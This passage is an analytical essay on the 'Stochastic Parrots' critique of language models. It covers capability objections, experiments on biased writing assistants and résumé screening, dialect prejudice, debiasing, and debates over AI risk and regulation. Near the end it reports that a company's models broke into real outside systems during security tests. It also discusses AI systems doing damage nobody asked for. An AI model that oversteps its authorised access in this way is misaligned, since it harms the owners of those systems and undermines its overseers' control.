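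They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus, which Weil retells in a profile of Bender for New York magazine. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, so it can only send the kind of praise that B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

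Bender and Koller limited their argument to learning from form alone. They accepted that a learner might pick up some meaning if it also had other information, such as pictures, or computer code with tests of what it should do.

Bender and Mitchell both discussed the phrase "stochastic parrots" again in 2026. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, summarized in AInauten's *Emily Bender sets the record straight on stochastic parrots* (2026), Bender said she meant it to describe language models that generate text, not all AI, and did not intend it as an insult.

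Mitchell titled a post "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay that quotes the post and disagrees with parts of it, she too says the description doesn't apply to "AI systems". In her account, the phrase refers to the faulty inference people make when they associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. She also worries that people treat the models as human. The essay agrees that this is a real problem but doubts that Bender and colleagues coined the phrase to warn about it.

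### The capability objection

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) made a stronger claim than either restatement. It said that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding, and that the text they produce is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

The performance of language models since then counts heavily against this. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Systems built on language models now prove major mathematical theorems. If these systems had learned only surface patterns, they should fail at problems as unfamiliar as new theorems. The essay also points to research suggesting that some models form partly coherent internal representations of the subjects they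 reason about. A table of which words tend to follow others would not contain such representations.

*Polly Wants a Better Argument* argues against the claim using Bender and Koller's own standard. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score for the result. A model that writes Java code can learn from whether its programs work, which gives it information about what the code does as well as what it looks like. Many models also learn from images. The essay concludes that the argument no longer applies to the leading models if it covers only systems trained to predict text, and that its premises are false if people extend it to the leading models.

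Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, raised another objection in 2021. He wrote that humans do not need any particular sense to form concepts, and cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. In lecture slides, Bender (2026) replies that he cannot show that language models have inner lives or relationships as people do, and that the comparison dehumanizes Deafblind people. The moral complaint is serious, but it does not explain how a system with no access to meaning could find a new proof.

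Eryk Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer on AI, defends more of the original passage. He argues that a model reflects how people talk about the world rather than the state of the world, and that it receives even a live train timetable as more text. But he finds the claim about the reader's state of mind hard to accept, because an industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. In *On Flocks*, he moves away from the parrot description for agentic systems, which carry out tasks in several steps.

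The 2021 claim is wrong about what today's systems can do. A philosopher could still define understanding to require taking part in human society, so that proving theorems would not count as evidence of it. But that definition would be little help in predicting which tasks a model will fail at, which was the purpose of the octopus story.

### The harms that remain

Most of the paper's warnings hold despite the objection. A model that understood every word could still write "woman doctor", and the phrase would affect readers in the same way. A more capable model would write better propaganda. The argument about translation depends partly on ability, since a better system makes fewer errors, although people may then check its work less often. The claim that has held up least well is that research on large language models was leading the field "down the garden path", away from systems with real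 understanding.

When a person writes something false or cruel, other people can challenge them and demand an explanation. Bender and colleagues warn that a model's text can enter a conversation with no one for others to challenge. They suggest asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This concern applies however capable the models are. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts it as legitimate, though it rejects most versions of the parrot argument.

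A law could narrow this gap, however, by holding a company responsible for its model's text. That would address much of the complaint without any change to the model.

### Experiments on readers and recruiters

For biased text to cause harm in this way, it must also change the people who read it. In 2021 this was mostly inferred from research on human prejudice, but researchers have since tested it directly.

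Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts, as 500 independent judges rated them, and their answers to a survey afterward.

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested 2,582 people in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and some saw suggested phrases that favored it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the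 assistant's side than the opinions of people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand and used four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved in the direction of the assistant's bias, whether liberal or conservative. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced, and warning them about its bias did not reduce the shift.

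Warnings can work in other circumstances. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic views that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favored sources from the opposing party. It was openly arguing with them, and the warning linked it to their political opponents. People may find it easier to resist an argument than a suggested phrase in their own essay.

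These effects are sizable for a short exercise, but the researchers had deliberately made the assistants one-sided and measured only short-term changes. They also tested political questions, while Bender and colleagues worry mainly about stereotypes, which writing assistants may affect differently. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) notes earlier findings that implicit biases are hard to change meaningfully. It also cites a study in which Indian authors who wrote with an AI system described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. That result is closer to representational harm, because the tool changed how people depicted their own culture.

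The best experiment on allocational harm is in *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025). They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios. In each, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and student organizations indicated their race. Most scenarios included recommendations from a simulated AI system. In one condition, the system favored White candidates over Black ones about 83% of the time, a rate based on the researchers' tests of real models.

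People chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the system favored one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task made people up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes about race and status.

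The experiment supports the claim that a biased system can bias the person who is supposed to check it. But people followed the advice whether it favored White or non-White candidates, so who is harmed depends on which group a real system favors. The task was also hypothetical and quick. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched a database themselves produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those the AI system produced alone. More deliberation led to fairer results, so employers may avoid some of the problem by giving staff time to think.

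### Who bears the costs

Bender and colleagues also argue that some people are harmed by language models without benefiting from them. A study they cite estimated that training a single model emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as 57 average people emit in a year. That figure includes an automated search for the best design, which is not part of an ordinary training run. Training BERT, a widely used model, took roughly as much energy as one flight across the United States.

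Dean's complaint that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ignored later gains in efficiency therefore had some merit. But the computing power used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and efficiency would have had to improve enormously to keep up. The paper also pointed out that running a popular model can eventually use more energy than training it.

Bender and colleagues' environmental argument was mainly about fairness. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan should bear the climate harm of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. One model adds very little to a flood, so the argument is stronger against the industry as a whole than against any single project.

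The neglect of languages is easier to document. More than 90% of the world's languages, which together had over a billion users, had little or no support from language technology. Only 7% of GPT-3's training data was in a language other than English. One multilingual model covered 104 languages but worked much better in some than in others. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that language technology can also benefit marginalized people, as when better speech recognition improves automatic captions for deaf people, but doubted that this required ever larger models.

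Companies pay workers, many of them in poorer countries, to label examples and rate answers for post-training. AInauten reports that Bender now regards exploitative data work as a major harm missing from the 2021 paper, along with the large-scale use of creative and intellectual work as training data. In March 2026, on their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), she and Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute DAIR, discussed an investigation of gig workers in East Africa who label data for the company Appen. DAIR also supports the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces and publish their findings. The complaint about labor does not depend on whether models understand language, and the post-training that made them more capable has also created more of this work.

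## Why they reject "debiasing" and "AI safety" as remedies

Gebru and Bender think debiasing and AI safety both let companies decide what the problem is. When researchers find bias in a model, its developer usually tries to fix the model through debiasing, which means making technical changes to data, models or outputs that aim to reduce measured bias. AI safety aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, though Gebru and Bender associate it mainly with fears about very powerful future ones.

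### What an audit can miss

Bender and colleagues considered tests for bias extremely valuable. They cited one showing that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words than it did other phrases. But they argued that no set of tests could find every such risk, so a model that passes them may still be harmful.

Debiasing is difficult partly because bias is hard to measure. Auditors cannot read millions of sentences, so they use software to score them for toxicity or sentiment, and this software is also biased. Perspective API, a toxicity detector, gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that mentioned marginalized groups. A developer who relied on it could improve a model's score by making the model mention gay people less often, which would itself be a representational harm.

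Auditors must also decide beforehand which groups to check. Most of the studies started from race and gender as Americans understand them, and could miss groups that suffer discrimination elsewhere. Combining traits makes the list of groups unmanageable. Six traits with four values each define 4⁶ = 4,096 groups, which would require 409,600 test cases in every language at 100 cases per group. But tests of BERT and GPT-2 had found intersectional effects like the one in Gender Shades, and an audit that skips the combinations could miss such effects.

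Finally, someone has to define unacceptable text. The #MeToo movement changed many people's views of sexual harassment, and men and women still judge it differently online. Software that flags inappropriate messages will match some people's judgments and not others'.

Better software can reduce the measurement problem, and auditors can add groups as complaints come in. Technical fixes can't resolve the political disagreement, although legislatures and courts settle similar questions about workplace harassment.

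Debiasing can also hide a problem without removing it. Hila Gonen and Goldberg, the critic of "Stochastic Parrots", provided some of the early evidence for this in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They examined word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, after other researchers had debiased them. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other stereotypically female words, such as "receptionist", so a program could recover the stereotype from a word's neighbors.

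### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found a similar pattern in 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted a method from linguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave each model texts in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and texts in Standard American English. They then had the model predict what the writer was like, without mentioning race in the prompts.

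Hofmann and colleagues identified the five adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly with African American English. Three of them ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the five that Americans most associated with Black people in studies from 1933 and 1951. The models' associations were less favorable than those in any of the human studies, based on people's ratings of each adjective. But when the researchers prompted the models directly about African Americans, most of the models gave more favorable answers than people had in the most recent study, from 2012.

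The use of African American English also affected the models' decisions. The models were least likely to match its speakers with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most likely to match them with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

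In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were post-trained with human ratings, the strongest associations were all positive when the question mentioned race and all negative when only the dialect suggested it. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that this training hides the prejudice and widens the gap. The gap widened because the models' open statements about race improved while their associations with the dialect stayed much the same. Post-training therefore reduced a representational harm but left the risk of allocational harm in place.

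Those models are now obsolete, and no court sentences people this way. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues later found a related problem in German. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, compared standard German with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with worse traits and made less favorable decisions about them. The bias was stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than when it contained dialect, the reverse of the American pattern. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about German dialects, which would support the point that auditors find only the biases they test for.

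### Whether partial fixes help

An incomplete fix can still help people. The companies named in Gender Shades sharply cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, and the newer chatbots in the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues did not share GPT-3.5's preference for White-sounding names. The three arguments about audits are good reasons not to certify a model as unbiased, but they don't justify leaving a known bias alone.

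A fix could backfire if it made people trust a system too much. Suppose debiasing halves a program's rate of unfair rejections, but reassured employers then use it to screen three times as many applicants. The program would make 1.5 times as many unfair rejections as before (0.5 × 3). Whether applicants were worse off overall would depend on how fairly people had screened them before.

Some harms come from systems that work well. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Buolamwini's work on facial recognition as a surveillance tool, which can endanger people both when it is accurate and when it fails. Making such a system equally accurate for everyone would also make it better at tracking the people it now misses, and would leave open whether the police should have it at all.

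### The reply to the "pause" letter

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, warned of a "loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*) and cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in support.

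Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major formally responded to the open letter on March 31, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" directed the discussion toward imagined risks.

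DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. In Scientific American the same year, Bender and Hanna listed the harms they considered the real threat, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers.

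### The TESCREAL argument

The response also called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organization. Longtermists believe that today's decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group longtermism with six overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism. Most of the seven involve the hope that technology will transform human beings or take them into space. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

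Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people and ideas, and trace them to 20th-century eugenics, which aimed to breed better humans. In Bender's summary, followers of these ideologies rank people by intelligence and want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would surpass even the people they rank highest. They also consider present suffering negligible compared with a future in which vast numbers of simulated people live in data centers across the galaxy.

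A calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how present suffering can come to look small. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he considered a future containing at least 10¹⁶ human lives. If someone reduced the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

That is 100 million lives, so a tiny reduction in the risk would be worth more than preventing a disaster certain to kill a million people today.

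Critics reply that this is guilt by association. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), accuse Torres and Gebru of treating very different movements as a conspiracy and overlooking their left-wing members. A shared history with eugenics also doesn't prove that a prediction about AI is false.

Fear of AI does not require longtermism either. A 1% chance that AI kills the 8 billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would be serious under almost any moral view. The disagreement is then about whether 1% is a reasonable estimate, which can't be settled by tracing the history of the idea. The TESCREAL argument is more useful for explaining why wealthy people who feared AGI also paid to build it.

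Some writers on the left accept both that AI poses existential risks and that power in the industry is too concentrated. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely says that managing those risks will mean confronting that concentration of power.

### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

Gebru sees the warnings as self-serving. In her interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, she said their coded message is that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the recent rise in such talk to planned stock offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic and to the defense contracts they want. She also recalled that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change, he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

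*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes people who fear AI and people who promote it as "two sides of the same coin" because both consider powerful, autonomous AI inevitable.

Companies gain from a reputation for building something immensely powerful. But warnings about the dangers of AI can help a company's sales and still be correct, and many academics who give them have no AI product to sell.

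In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

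The study is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one AI risk at a time. It is weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and whom it did not study. Reading headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

Gebru's third charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that technology leaders market their systems as "superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable those systems are. She said they then lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days before the interview, leading AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump.

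Voluntary standards fit her description well, because a company can usually break them without a legal penalty. Mandatory rules can also help large companies if compliance costs more than small competitors can afford, although legislators can exempt small developers. The charge is less convincing against compulsory testing by outsiders, which would give those outsiders power over the company.

Existing law also has gaps. An applicant may never learn that software caused a rejection, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. For the second problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes higher damages for smaller accidents that could have turned into disasters (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Gebru and some people who worry about catastrophe therefore want similar things on liability.

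### Bridges and break-ins

Gebru also objects to the idea that models "go rogue". In a Wired interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that after a collapse, people ask who built the bridge so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Gebru's comparison rightly places responsibility on the company that built the models and ran the tests. But engineers also study how a bridge failed so that the next one will stand, and safety researchers try to do the same with models.

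The break-ins also weaken the claim in *The AI Con* that the evidence for the feared scenarios is "thin" and perhaps "nonexistent". Those scenarios depend on capable systems doing damage that nobody asked for, and there is now evidence of that, though the break-ins were far less serious than human extinction.

### Testing a system that has no defined task

Engineers can inspect a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, argues that a general-purpose chatbot "is never going to be safe" because it has no well-defined task. Speech recognition takes a recording and should return the words in it. If D is the range of recordings people will use, f(x) the system's transcript of recording x and R(x) the correct one, the error rate is

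P(f(x) ≠ R(x)), with x drawn from D

Testers can estimate this from a sample. With a chatbot, they do not know D, because people can type anything, and many requests have no single correct R(x).

Testing more does not fully solve the problem. If n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. This limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system.

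However, developers can define some things a model must never do without defining everything it should do. For example, they can test whether it gives instructions for making a nerve agent. They learn little from such tests about dangers that nobody thought to list, and bias audits have the same weakness.

A defined task does not make a system safe either. The products in Gender Shades had an extremely simple task and still failed badly, but because the task was defined, Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the failure.

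Gebru gives the example of Whisper, an OpenAI system that transcribes and translates speech, which doctors use for notes on patients. Earlier speech recognition made mistakes, but Whisper can invent whole passages. Gebru recalls a case in which it turned a remark about a necklace into a story about a man with a "terror knife" who killed people. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found invented phrases in about 1% of the transcripts they examined. These were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disability that often causes long pauses.

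### Small tools for particular communities

Gebru would replace the single giant model with many small tools, each built for a specific purpose. She often cites Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organization that collects recordings to help revive the Māori language. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku Media refused because its work has to serve Māori people first. Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP also choose their data carefully and use models that need fewer resources.

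Small companies that specialize in particular languages struggle to compete. After Meta announced a model that it said could translate 200 languages, including 55 African ones, some potential investors told these companies to close. Potential customers asked them to come back when they covered more languages. Gebru suggests a federation in which the companies share data and offer customers a single interface, while each continues to work on the languages it knows.

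They could also share computers. DAIR calculated that a $400,000 cluster would replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. The cluster would pay for itself in about two and a half months, not counting electricity and staff.

Gebru gives no figures comparing the accuracy of these tools and large models, so it is unclear how much quality users would gain or lose. Her case is stronger on ownership, because a community that controls its data can refuse a use it dislikes, even if a large company's model translates equally well. Funding is the main obstacle. In an interview with Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026), she said research money needs to come from somewhere other than corporations or the military.

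### How the four differ

Bender rejects the term "AI" itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. She says it now means "venture capitalists, please give us money" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, 2026). In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), she and Inie also object to saying that chatbots make "mistakes", because humanlike descriptions can hide the systems' limitations.

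Bender is equally critical of calls for "ethical" or "responsible" use. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call this position an untenable middle ground that requires people to defend companies such as OpenAI and Google. They advise people to name the particular tool they need. For instance, a historian who uses software to turn scanned pages into text has no reason to defend chatbots.

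Naming the tool makes debates clearer, since a rule for facial recognition need not apply to translation. But Bender also writes that the functions sold as AI belong to separate, purpose-built systems. This is true of programs that play chess or predict protein shapes, but current chatbots use the same model to translate, write software and prove theorems.

Mitchell's position is closer to that of safety researchers. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code on its own. They argue that the risks to people grow as autonomy increases, and they recommend keeping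 humans in control. This argument doesn't require believing that the software has a mind.

Gebru criticizes the industry but sometimes cooperates with it. In 2023 she signed a statement against AI harms along with researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Bender and Hanna are less conciliatory. The description of a November 2026 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 criticized leading Democrats for moving closer to the technology industry and "'AI safety' grifters".

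Buolamwini starts with the people she calls the "excoded", those whom AI systems harm or exclude. Her examples in *Unmasking AI* (2023) include a patient left without care because of a hospital's software and an applicant whose résumé a program screens out. She argues that such systems can kill people slowly by denying them health care, housing or work. Attention to hypothetical dangers, she argues, can draw money and legislation away from these cases. She still supports the restrictions that campaigners against autonomous weapons have long sought.
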